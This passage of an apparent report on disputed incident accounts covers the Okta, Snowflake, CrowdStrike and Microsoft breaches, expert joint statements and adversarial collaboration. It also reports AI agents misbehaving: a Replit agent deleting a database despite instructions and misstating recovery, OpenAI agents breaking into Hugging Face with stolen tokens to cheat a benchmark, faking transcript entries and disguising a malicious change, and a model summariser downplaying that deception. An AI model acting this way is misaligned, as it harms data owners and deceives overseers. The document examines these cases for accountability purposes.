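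Cloudflare was the most critical of Okta. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, urged Okta to take every report of a breach seriously. They wrote that the intruder still had access to the support system on 18 October, but Okta says it shut the intruder out on 17 October. Okta's timeline may explain the difference. Its staff missed some files downloaded in the final hours and cancelled the tokens in them only on 19 October, so the intruder could have used a stolen token to attack Cloudflare after losing access to the support system.

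The customers' accounts corrected the public story about timing, but no customer could have discovered from its own logs that Okta had underestimated how many customers the breach affected. On 29 November, Okta disclosed that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system (KrebsOnSecurity, 2023). Okta's first investigation had missed some of the intruder's actions, according to Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023). For about 97% of users the intruder got only a name and an email address, but many of them were administrators, whom a criminal could target with fake messages.

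Okta had also made its earlier revision hard to follow. TechTarget found that the detailed post of 3 November seemed to have replaced the original notice entirely, so readers needed a web archive to see what had changed.

Cloudflare's account turned out to be incomplete too. In October it said it had contained the attack before the intruder could establish a lasting presence. But of the thousands of credentials that leaked through Okta, it had failed to replace one token and three account passwords, because staff wrongly believed that nobody used them. Cloudflare later admitted in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, that an intruder had used them to get into its internal wiki and source code in November. The case is very similar to that of the old key at Mosswell. Nobody outside Cloudflare could have known about the four credentials, but the company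 described the mistake in detail, even though the admission was damaging for a business that sells security.

All three customers that published accounts could read their own logs, and because they sell security products, they had a commercial reason to show how quickly they reacted. BeyondTrust's post lists the alerts its software would have given other Okta customers. The intruder also opened files belonging to 131 other customers and took over the sessions of two of them. Neither of those two had published anything by the time of Okta's report. The Okta case is good evidence for separate accounts when the affected parties are skilled and want to speak, but much weaker evidence of what a small company would do.

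### A joint statement that no customer signed

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In spring 2024 criminals logged in to many of its customers' databases, copied the contents and demanded money. On 2 June Snowflake issued a joint statement with CrowdStrike and Mandiant, two security companies it had brought in to investigate. They said they had found no evidence that a flaw or breach in Snowflake's platform had caused the thefts (Snowflake, 2024). They blamed passwords that criminals had bought, or had stolen with malware, and accounts that required only a password. They also disclosed that an intruder had entered a former employee's demonstration accounts, which held no sensitive data.

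The statement was fairly prompt, since Snowflake had learned of the suspicious logins only on 23 May. It also included instructions customers could follow at once: require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), restrict where users could log in from, and replace their passwords. In July Snowflake reported that CrowdStrike and Mandiant had finished their investigations and confirmed the main finding.

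But all three signatories were on the supplier's side of the dispute. No customer that had lost data signed the statement, which mentions only a "limited number" of customers that might be affected and does not name them or describe what the criminals took. Snowflake declined to give Cybersecurity Dive a figure. About a week later, Mandiant put the number at up to 165, CyberScoop reported. Snowflake had a good reason not to name its customers without their consent, but it could have published a count.

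Mandiant had begun helping affected organisations weeks before the statement, so it had seen some of the customers' evidence. Readers can't tell whether those organisations agreed with the statement Mandiant signed.

The customers might have questioned the advice to require multi-factor authentication, because Snowflake did not announce a policy that let an administrator demand it from every user in an account until 9 July. In September Snowflake said it would make multi-factor authentication the default for users in new accounts, and in December it promised to block password-only logins by November 2025. These changes suggest a root cause on Snowflake's side, since it had let customers protect sensitive data with only a password. In the joint statement, the three companies concentrated on whether the platform had a flaw and did not discuss why it allowed this.

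Whether such a permissive default is a flaw is a matter of judgement, and the hired forensic experts showed the most bias on such matters. The Stack's *Snowflake* reported that Snowflake had brought in the two firms to confirm its position. It also reported that Hudson Rock, a security company, had deleted its rival explanation, apparently after a legal threat. Hudson Rock may have been wrong, but readers can no longer compare its explanation with Snowflake's.

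The argument continued after the statement. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2024), which groups related federal lawsuits in the United States, expected Snowflake's security practices to be an important issue in every case, because plaintiffs said the company shared responsibility for security with its customers. In October 2025 a federal court in Montana allowed consumers to pursue their claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025). The consumers sued Snowflake and its corporate customers together. The two sides might have written a real joint account, but as co-defendants they had good reason to blame each other.

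### Delta and CrowdStrike before a judge

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty security software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines recovered more slowly than its American rivals. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its direct losses at more than $500 million, according to ASIS International.

The two companies began arguing in public within weeks. Fortune (2024) reported that Ed Bastian, Delta's chief executive, accused CrowdStrike of offering nothing beyond free consulting advice. CrowdStrike said its chief executive had contacted Bastian and got no answer. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed the slow recovery on outdated systems at Delta. Delta sued in October, accusing CrowdStrike of releasing the update with almost no testing, and to every customer at once instead of in stages (CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit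 Against CrowdStrike* sets out both positions).

Delta's lawyers mostly explained why the computers crashed, while CrowdStrike's side mostly explained why Delta took so long to restart them. An engineer at another airline needs both explanations, because the first is a reason to demand staged updates from suppliers and the second is a reason to check how quickly their own airline could rebuild its systems. Neither company had much reason to volunteer its own part in the disruption, although Bastian did say that Delta depended on Windows more than other airlines did. The US Department of Transportation opened an inquiry into Delta's recovery, which could have supplied what Delta left out.

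The last widely reported ruling came on 16 May 2025, when Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia let much of Delta's case against CrowdStrike proceed. Delta may try to prove gross negligence (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). It may also pursue a claim that CrowdStrike committed computer trespass by changing Delta's machines without permission.

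News outlets described even the ruling differently. ch-aviation reported that the lawsuit could continue except for two withdrawn claims. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that Ellerbe had thrown out the most serious allegations and that the contract would probably cap any damages. Both outlets were describing a decision about whether Delta's claims could go ahead, made before any court had tested either company's evidence.

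A lawsuit can force companies to produce documents they would never publish, so Delta has more power over CrowdStrike than BeyondTrust had over Okta. But much of CrowdStrike's defence rests on legal arguments, including its claim that the contract authorised the update. Engineers can't learn how to make updates safer from those arguments. If the companies settle, the documents may also stay private.

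### Six months with the wrong explanation

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China used a stolen signing key to read email at 22 organisations on Microsoft's Exchange Online service, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The key let them create login tokens that the service would accept. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives a neutral account. The US government had set up the board, with members from government and industry, to study major cyber incidents. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, but Microsoft cooperated, and the board drew on interviews with 20 organisations.

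On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published the results of its investigation in a blog post. It wrote that a crashed system had saved a copy of its memory containing the key, that staff had moved the copy to a less protected network, and that the hackers had probably taken it from there. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised it had never found a copy containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but left the post unchanged.

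When the board asked about a correction, Microsoft answered that describing its deliberations would reveal "attorney-client privileged information". It said it would keep considering an update once its investigation was complete. After more questions, it added a correction to the post on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the board's report. The investigation was still unfinished, so Microsoft could have corrected the post earlier.

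Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material". The board rightly disagreed, because customers thought Microsoft had found the flaw the hackers used. Nobody knew how the hackers had got the key, so nobody could be sure that the flaw was fixed. The board, a neutral investigator, couldn't find the cause either because Microsoft no longer had the necessary logs, but it did tell readers that the cause was unknown.

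Microsoft's customers could not have corrected its account of the intrusion themselves. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alerts. The Commerce Department had not bought the logs. Microsoft first told it that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, but logs Microsoft provided later showed that they first gained access on 6 June. British investigators could not verify Microsoft's claims about earlier activity because the British victims lacked the same logs. The board recommended that cloud providers supply such logs by default at no extra charge. An AI developer could similarly commit to giving any organisation whose systems its agent enters a copy of the relevant commands, so that even a small company could check the developer's account.

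Besides reporting the facts, the board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It did not print a reply from the company, whereas an accident investigator following Annex 13 might have had to print a country's objections. Many of the report's footnotes cite only an "anonymized" source, which may have encouraged people to talk but makes the claims harder to check.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The dismissals stopped the board's investigation of a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. Although the board was independent of Microsoft, the department appointed its members and could dismiss them.

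### How legal privilege shapes the text

Microsoft had already revealed that the post was wrong, and in its answer to the board it claimed privilege only over its discussions about what to do next. Even this narrow claim delayed an explanation that its customers needed.

Privilege claims over forensic reports are broader. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, courts deciding whether a report is privileged consider whether outside lawyers hired and supervised the investigators, who paid them, what services they provided, whom else they worked with, what they wrote and who received it. Each factor gives a cautious lawyer a reason to make a report less useful. For example, recommending repairs or sending the report to the engineers who would make them makes the work look like ordinary business.

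The 2020 ruling that made Capital One hand over Mandiant's report shows how this happens. The bank had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and the agreement its lawyers signed afterwards described much the same services. The bank had classed Mandiant's retainer as a business-critical expense, not a legal one, and it gave the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountants. The federal court in Virginia concluded that the bank would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. A safety engineer would probably see sharing the findings with fifty employees as one of the better things the bank did.

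Breach lawyers can reply that their job is to protect the client, and that without confidentiality the client might investigate less or put nothing in writing. The US Supreme Court used a similar argument in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), when it held that employees must be able to speak frankly to a company's lawyers. It also held that privilege covers what people tell the lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff can still demand the server logs and question the engineers.

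That is a good answer to a plaintiff with lawyers and experts, but not to a third company that wants to avoid the same breach. Such a company can't demand anything, and raw logs would be of little use to it without an explanation. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, companies also frequently lose the fight over these reports, so a company that follows its lawyers' tactics may give up a useful document and still not get the protection it wanted.

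Companies can reduce the conflict by running two investigations. After a breach at the retailer Target, one team carried out an ordinary investigation of the cause, and another helped the lawyers prepare for lawsuits. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota protected most of the lawyers' material from disclosure, partly because the ordinary investigation was separate. Arden could do the same and show Mosswell the engineers' report. However, Arden's staff would know that Mosswell's lawyers might use anything in it, so they would be tempted to keep frank discussion of the earlier tests in the lawyers' file.

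The interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues have limits besides the small sample. Baker (2022) says on *The Cyberlaw Podcast* that they also covered companies' security teams and insurance brokers. Lawyers have taken over work that investigators and insurers used to direct, so some of those interviewed may have had a grudge against them. The study also couldn't measure whether companies with written reports later had fewer breaches. Cloudflare is a counterexample, because it hired CrowdStrike to examine the November intrusion and still published a long account, including its failure to replace the four credentials.

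### When the agent offers its own explanation

In the July 2025 dispute between Replit and one of its customers, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software, also gave an account of events. The customer, technology investor Jason Lemkin, had been building an app with the agent for nine days when it deleted his database of business executives, despite an instruction to change nothing.

Lemkin questioned the agent and posted its answers online. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked, rated the damage 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. It also told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version of the database would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he then recovered the data himself. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, restoring an earlier version also reverses changes to the database.

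The agent was therefore wrong about something its user could check in a few minutes, which is a good reason to doubt its account of its motives. Anthropic made a similar mistake a year later with Claude's written reasoning. An agent's answers after an incident are worth keeping as evidence of how it responds to questions, but they can't establish why it acted.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute that the agent had deleted live data, and called this unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve the restore function and add a planning-only mode for the agent. The first change suggests that the deletion happened partly because an experimental tool could alter live data, which the agent's confession had not mentioned. Other companies could check for the same weakness without knowing anything about the agent's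 reasoning.

The disagreement was about how serious the incident had been. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a *Fast Company* article about Replit's side of the story. *Fast Company* denied that the incident was a catastrophic software failure and warned that customers might overestimate what coding agents can do. It also credited Replit with recovering the data, whereas *Fortune* credited Lemkin. Replit's system records should show who restored the database and when.

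## Reports written together by opposing sides

Courts and scientists get opponents to write one document, usually by letting each side keep its own view in the text, so that the two sides have to agree only on what they disagree about. Neither Snowflake's joint statement nor OpenAI's July announcement was a joint account of this kind. Snowflake signed its statement with two firms it had hired. OpenAI announced in its headline that it and Hugging Face would "partner", but OpenAI controlled the text.

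### Rival experts in court

In an English civil case, each side often hires its own expert. Under rule 35.12 of the Civil Procedure Rules, the court can order the experts to discuss the issues, try to agree, and write a statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. The judge can choose the issues, so neither side can exclude an awkward question.

The Academy of Experts' *Experts Joint Statement* says the document must also give the basis for each agreement, any new issues and any further work the experts recommend. An expert who has significantly changed their opinion should explain the change. That last rule would have helped Okta's readers, who needed a web archive to see what the company had revised.

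The court rule makes it easier for experts to speak frankly. Nobody may refer to their discussion at trial unless the parties agree, and a point the experts agree on doesn't bind the parties unless they expressly accept it. But the judge sees the experts' joint statement, as St John's Chambers' *Part 35 and the Experts’ Joint Statement* (2019) explains. If an expert for Arden, the invented developer, agreed that its staff had twice seen the agent searching for keys, Arden's lawyers could still contest the claim, though with a weaker case.

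Outside court, Arden and its supplier Mosswell would have to put these protections in a contract. Mosswell's customers would not be parties to it, so they could probably still use the statement in their own lawsuits.

Expert witnesses have a duty to the court, and the Ministry of Justice requires each expert's report to confirm that they have complied with it. The duty may not remove the bias that Murrie and colleagues found in hired experts, but an engineer on Arden's payroll doesn't even have that duty. St John's Chambers warns that the experts' discussion can turn into a "proxy war", and notes that lawyers disagree about whether lawyers should attend. It sees some merit in having an independent lawyer chair the meeting.

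Australian courts use a similar method. The Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence & Expert Witnesses* describes a joint report in which the experts sort the issues into those on which they agree, partly agree or disagree. The court's *Draft Instructions for Expert Conferences* make experts responsible for first drafts on particular topics, and every expert must approve the final text. The experts may not show any draft to the parties' lawyers, even afterwards.

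That last rule would help with an AI incident. If Arden's lawyers saw the report only after both experts had approved it, they couldn't quietly remove the sentence about the earlier tests from a draft, though they could still tell their expert beforehand what to avoid.

The experts may then testify together, which lawyers call "concurrent evidence" or the "hot tub". This is now normal in civil trials in New South Wales, according to Mondaq's *Guide to concurrent evidence in New South Wales*. Each expert can respond to the other's point while the judge still has it in mind. In the maths experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins, listeners made better decisions after reading advisers' replies to each other.

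Oxera's *Using the 'hot tub'* describes experts who disagreed because the two sides had given them different assumptions. Nobody had asked whether either expert would reach the other's conclusion if they accepted the other's assumptions. Instead, the experts argued about the assumptions, which was largely pointless because they had no first-hand knowledge of the facts.

The same thing could happen with the break-in at Mosswell, where Arden counts forty minutes and Mosswell counts six days. Arden's expert would probably say yes if asked, "Assuming that the key worked for six days, were the records exposed for six days?" The two sides would then disagree only about which number belongs in the first sentence.

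Courts want these reports partly to save time. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *SC GEN 11* (2005) lists narrowing the issues and resolving cases quickly and cheaply among the aims. A third company trying to avoid a similar break-in would also need the evidence behind each disputed point. A judge can order reluctant experts to meet, but two companies that have not gone to court can decline.

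### Agreeing on the test before the result

Scientists who disagree can often run a new experiment as well as list their differences. In adversarial collaboration, opponents design the experiment together and say beforehand what they expect. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) used this method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* to study the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about its cause, and Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

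The mistake concerns Linda, an invented woman who is outspoken and cares about discrimination. In earlier work by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people judged by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group.

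Hertwig suspected that the wording caused the mistake in a version that asked for numbers of women. Some people might take "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean both groups added together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed two clearer phrases, "bank tellers who are feminists" and "bank tellers and are feminists". Both men expected the first to remove the mistake, but only Hertwig expected the second to do so.

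Different groups of students then estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. In some experiments they also judged unrelated categories, such as schoolteachers. The table gives the average estimates.

| Description | Experiment 1: one extra category | Experiment 2: no extra categories | Experiment 3: five extra categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
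| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |

An estimate well above the one for bank tellers counted as the mistake. In the first experiment all three phrases produced the mistake, so Kahneman was right about "and are" and both men were wrong about "who are". As agreed beforehand, each could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig removed the extra category, and the mistake disappeared with both of his phrases. Kahneman added five categories and asked students to rank them first, and the mistake returned with "and are".

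None of the three had expected the extra categories to affect the two wordings so differently. Hertwig and Kahneman agreed that the categories made people compare, and that comparing made the mistake more likely. They wrote separate, signed sections on the rest. Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had "conclusively rejected" Hertwig's explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to say that the wording played no role when people compared. A single sentence that both could accept would probably have been much vaguer than either view.

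Mellers and colleagues also published a list of rules that would have made the work easier. Each side should say in advance which results would change its mind, and the arbiter should record the answers. The arbiter should also control the data. If one side refuses to cooperate, it loses its chance to comment, and the arbiter should be free to publish with only the other side.

They had introduced the method as new. Four months later, in an *Erratum* (2001), they reported that Edwin Locke had told them he had already worked in a similar way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

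The Cogitate consortium later used the method on a much larger scale to test two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and that it arises mainly towards the back of the brain.

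Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on the predictions, what would count as a pass or a fail, and how they would interpret each outcome. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, two years before the main results. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data without the theories' supporters.

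*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports on 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity in three ways. They used a third of the sample to refine the analysis and the rest for the final test.

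Both theories got some predictions right and others wrong. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. Recordings from that area showed whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but mostly not which way it was facing. Integrated information theory predicted that regions at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while the image was visible, but the researchers did not find this.

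The consortium's agreed test covered where each theory places consciousness in the brain, because each theory's mathematical or computational core is hard to test directly. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that supporters can therefore change the location and keep the core. The test did not end the argument. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to pick a winner, and supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* also points out that weak equipment can't explain the missing second burst, since the recordings picked up responses to vanishing images elsewhere in the brain.

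The companies can agree on how to interpret some evidence before they compare logs, even though nobody can plan an experiment before an unexpected break-in. For example, Arden and Mosswell might agree that any use of the key after the first forty minutes would count as a continuing intrusion, which would make it harder for Arden to call a later login insignificant. This works only for questions that the companies have not already answered privately, so they would have to start early.

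### When the harmed party has no experts

Kahneman and Hertwig were both experienced researchers, and each could check the other's work. Patients and bereaved relatives usually can't check a hospital's investigation of its own mistake. *Patient and Family Involvement in Serious Incident Investigations* (Ramsey, McHugh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 27 papers and found that most patients and families valued being involved.

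*The Learn Together programme (part A)* found limited evidence that involving patients and relatives affects investigations or their outcomes. It does cite two American studies in which patients and relatives identified an average of three factors that had contributed to an incident.

The Learn Together programme aimed to give English investigators and families practical guidance. More than fifty people, including patients, relatives, investigators and lawyers, helped to design it. In *The Learn Together programme (part B)*, Ramsey, Waring and colleagues (2025) then followed 29 investigations that used the guidance over 15 months. They worked with four trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and a national body that investigated maternity cases independently. They carried out 127 interviews, but only 12 patients or relatives took part, and in 20 of the investigations they interviewed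 only the investigator.

The guidance helped investigators involve families in a more organised way, and families learned from it how, when and why they could take part. But investigators at the trusts often had to do a "pre-investigation" to find out whom to contact. They also had to decide whether getting in touch would help people or make them relive the event. The researchers use "compounded harm" to mean the further damage an insensitive process can do, such as leaving a family feeling powerless or manipulated.

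The independent body largely avoided these difficulties because it had full-time investigators, more support and an established process. But its independence made it harder for families and hospitals to rebuild their relationship. The body offered a meeting between the family, the hospital and its own investigators once the report was final.

Sharing the draft was important in every case. The independent body sent its draft to the hospital to check for accuracy, corrected it, and then did the same with the family. One trust had shared a draft with a family only once, after the trust's executives had approved it. Families could correct these reports but did not write them, so this is evidence about commenting on a draft rather than writing a report jointly.

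All the sites still had trouble turning the findings into changes. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether involving families prevents later harm. The researchers' earlier review found that fear of lawsuits discouraged involvement even in programmes designed to get around it.

A small company that an AI agent has broken into may have to go through the events again while it is still repairing the damage. The developer could give the company a named contact, let it help choose the questions, show it a draft of the passages about its losses, and accept a refusal to take part. Mosswell's customers might want only to know which of their files the agent copied and to correct any mistakes.

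### A joint schedule for the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI and Hugging Face have expert staff and their own records, so they could have produced something close to an English joint statement. The illustrative schedule below is based on their published accounts, but neither company wrote or approved it. An asterisk marks an entry that at least one of them would have had a reason to remove if they had drafted the schedule before publishing their findings.

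| Question | Agreed fact | OpenAI's view | Hugging Face's view | Evidence holder | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When were warning signs visible? | Agents were in Hugging Face's servers from 11 to 13 July | Signs appeared in May, June and early July, and some could have led to an earlier response* | No published view on OpenAI's warnings; its own urgent alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day* | OpenAI for its alerts and staff messages; Hugging Face for its alerts and account records | Ask outside security staff, who don't know what followed, whether the 27 June alert should have stopped the test; search Hugging Face's records for agents' activity in May* |
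| Why did the agents attack? | They were trying to cheat on ExploitGym | According to its technical report, they were looking for the solutions | As far as it could infer, they wanted the solutions | OpenAI | Have one reader chosen by each company classify the same 100 transcripts separately* |
| What data did they reach? | Datasets apparently linked to two benchmarks, and some source code | Private dataset rows and archives, and four private code repositories* | The only customer content was in five datasets; the agents also read some records of searches | Both companies | Match every item on OpenAI's list to a dataset and its owner* |

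The first row raises questions for both companies. OpenAI discloses in its technical report that on 13 May an agent in training looked for a file using a Hugging Face access token it had found on the public internet. On 26 May other agents found six such tokens, created a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small relay program there. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected with the July attack. Hugging Face could check its records for both dates to see whether it also had a chance to notice something.

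Hugging Face wrote in its first notice that it had improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach somebody within minutes "any day of the week". The break-in started on a Saturday, so the old alerts may have been slower at weekends, but the company hasn't said so.

The second row shows a danger in letting two parties decide what counts as agreed. Both companies at first believed that the agents wanted the solutions, and could easily have recorded this as agreed before Wijk and colleagues disputed it. A schedule therefore needs room for outside evidence, and the agreed column should contain only the narrower statement that the agents were trying to cheat.

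A better test would be to run the agents again after telling them that only the flag counts. If they still attacked outside systems, fear of the scorer would look like a weaker explanation. But OpenAI has restricted access to the main model and told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers couldn't use it. Rerunning the test with the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would be a poor substitute because the investigators estimate that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Classifying old transcripts by hand is more practical, though less conclusive.

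For the third row, the companies mostly need to compare lists. For example, OpenAI reports that one agent read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models, but it doesn't say whether that dataset was one of Hugging Face's five.

Dubach notes that Hugging Face also corrected its description of the datasets after it published its timeline. In the version that Schneier reproduced in August, the names and files of the five datasets only "suggest a connection" to the benchmarks' challenges and solutions. In an English joint statement, an expert would have had to explain any significant change of opinion.

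If either company could veto any entry, all six entries with an asterisk might disappear. Readers would learn that agents broke in to get test solutions and reached customer content in five datasets, but not whether there were earlier warnings, exactly what OpenAI's agents took, or how to check the explanation. The schedule would still look fairly complete because it would list the agreed facts and who holds the evidence.

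It would be safer not to give the companies such a veto, although they might not have used it, since OpenAI later published most of what it would have had a reason to remove. Only the agreed column should need both companies' approval. Each company should write its own view, and an independent editor should add the missing tests. The editor could publish on a fixed date and print "no answer" wherever a company had left a gap, much as the arbiter in an adversarial collaboration can publish without one side.

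Even with such an editor, a schedule drafted in July would probably have had no row for the German wiki, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet publicly connected the company with the edits.

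## Outside investigators of AI incidents: access, legal duties and proposals

Independent editors and investigators depend on the company that built an AI agent for most of the evidence about it. OpenAI had no legal duty to admit outsiders when METR and Redwood Research began to study its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so the terms on which it gave them access show roughly what a developer will accept voluntarily. Lawmakers have since begun to discuss what access the law should require developers to give.

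### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a contractor for METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. OpenAI had planned for two days at its offices, but it invited them back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August. They published on 26 August.

Wijk and colleagues had seven questions to answer. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. METR had published close versions of these six the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The question was reasonable because many ExploitGym tasks were impossible, but a "yes" also moves some of the attention from OpenAI's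 training to a benchmark that other people wrote.

OpenAI chose the period covered, from 26 June, when a model first took administrator control of Artifactory, to 13 July, the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. These dates are reasonable for a report about Hugging Face, but they left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The terms also excluded attacks on other targets, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of its own investigation and planned repairs.

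Arden, the invented developer, would welcome similar terms. If the review period started on the day its agent broke into Mosswell, an investigator could answer every question correctly without learning about the two earlier tests.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the investigators had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's failures as an organisation. OpenAI described some of those failures itself on the same day, but because of the limits on the investigation, no outsider had checked its description.

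### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. Its staff had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The full copy of the agents' message board arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

During the second visit, the investigators first measured how much was missing by trying to trace random messages to the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of the fifteen messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple search, much like one the investigators had proposed, and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The final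 set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

OpenAI had turned down a similar request on 3 August because collecting the data would take too long. The investigators had been willing to publish without the data if they could describe the gap. A report based on the second visit would have covered less than a third of the activity and missed the agents' false entries in their own transcripts, which the investigators discovered only on the third visit.

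An investigator with no power to demand evidence can apparently get more by working out how much is missing and planning to publish the figure. This worked with OpenAI because the company was willing to check the figure and act on it. A less cooperative developer could have let the investigators publish a weak report and then criticised its weaknesses.

The investigators also interviewed nine researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model responsible for about 95% of the activity.

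### What Hugging Face contributed

The investigators' two main sources, the message board and the transcripts, came from OpenAI. In describing their methods, they mention no private logs from Hugging Face or interviews with its staff. They do cite Hugging Face's public timeline, for instance on when the company shut the agents out. The only comments they mention in their record of the drafting process came from OpenAI.

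Hugging Face could not have helped much with the main subject, the agents' reasoning, but it could have helped with several smaller matters. For example, OpenAI and the investigators gave different accounts of how many of the credentials that agents found on 10 July were valid, and Hugging Face was in the best position to know.

Hugging Face's record of about 17,600 actions also had reliable times. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the investigators estimated this from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on times they already knew, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours out. They then checked their estimates for 20 actions against exact times from OpenAI. Using Hugging Face's record would have allowed a much larger check that did not depend on OpenAI.

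The body that investigated English maternity cases sent its drafts to both the hospital and the family. A similar step here would have taken the investigators a few days at most, although OpenAI might have objected to another company seeing a draft that still contained OpenAI's trade secrets.

### Who could change the words

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The investigators sent it six drafts between 1 and 21 August, and it responded four times, the last two days before publication. It removed material and also gave feedback that led to changes in "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone".

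The investigators marked many of the removals. Their private report to OpenAI had included more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed various figures and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report notes.

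This is far from the worst case in the ten-fact example, where Arden could delete every fact that hurt it. OpenAI let the investigators publish a motive for the attack that contradicted the one OpenAI gave. The limits on dates and questions probably kept more out of the report than the redactions did. Readers can see those limits, but they would need the earlier drafts to see what a change of emphasis or tone did.

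METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their substantive claims. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the hope of another invitation may bias an investigator towards the developer, as a fee might. The experiment with forensic experts found a bias towards the side that had hired them.

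They gave several reasons for accepting the terms. They thought it very valuable for outsiders to start early, while the company was still working out what had happened. OpenAI had also shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they hoped other developers would follow its example. If they had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of the motive, which they believed was wrong.

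### An analyst that took part in the attack

Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, or even six months. OpenAI gave the investigators free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth. The model's safety filters interfered with the work at first, so OpenAI provided a version without them. Hugging Face had the same problem in July and had to switch to a Chinese model. An investigator without the developer's support would need a large budget and a model that will process records of a cyberattack.

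GPT-5.6 Sol had also carried out a small part of the attack. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The copy of Sol that summarised this case did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

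The investigators caught this misleading summary because they looked at the case again, and they had more than a thousand pages of such analysis to check.

### Was it independent?

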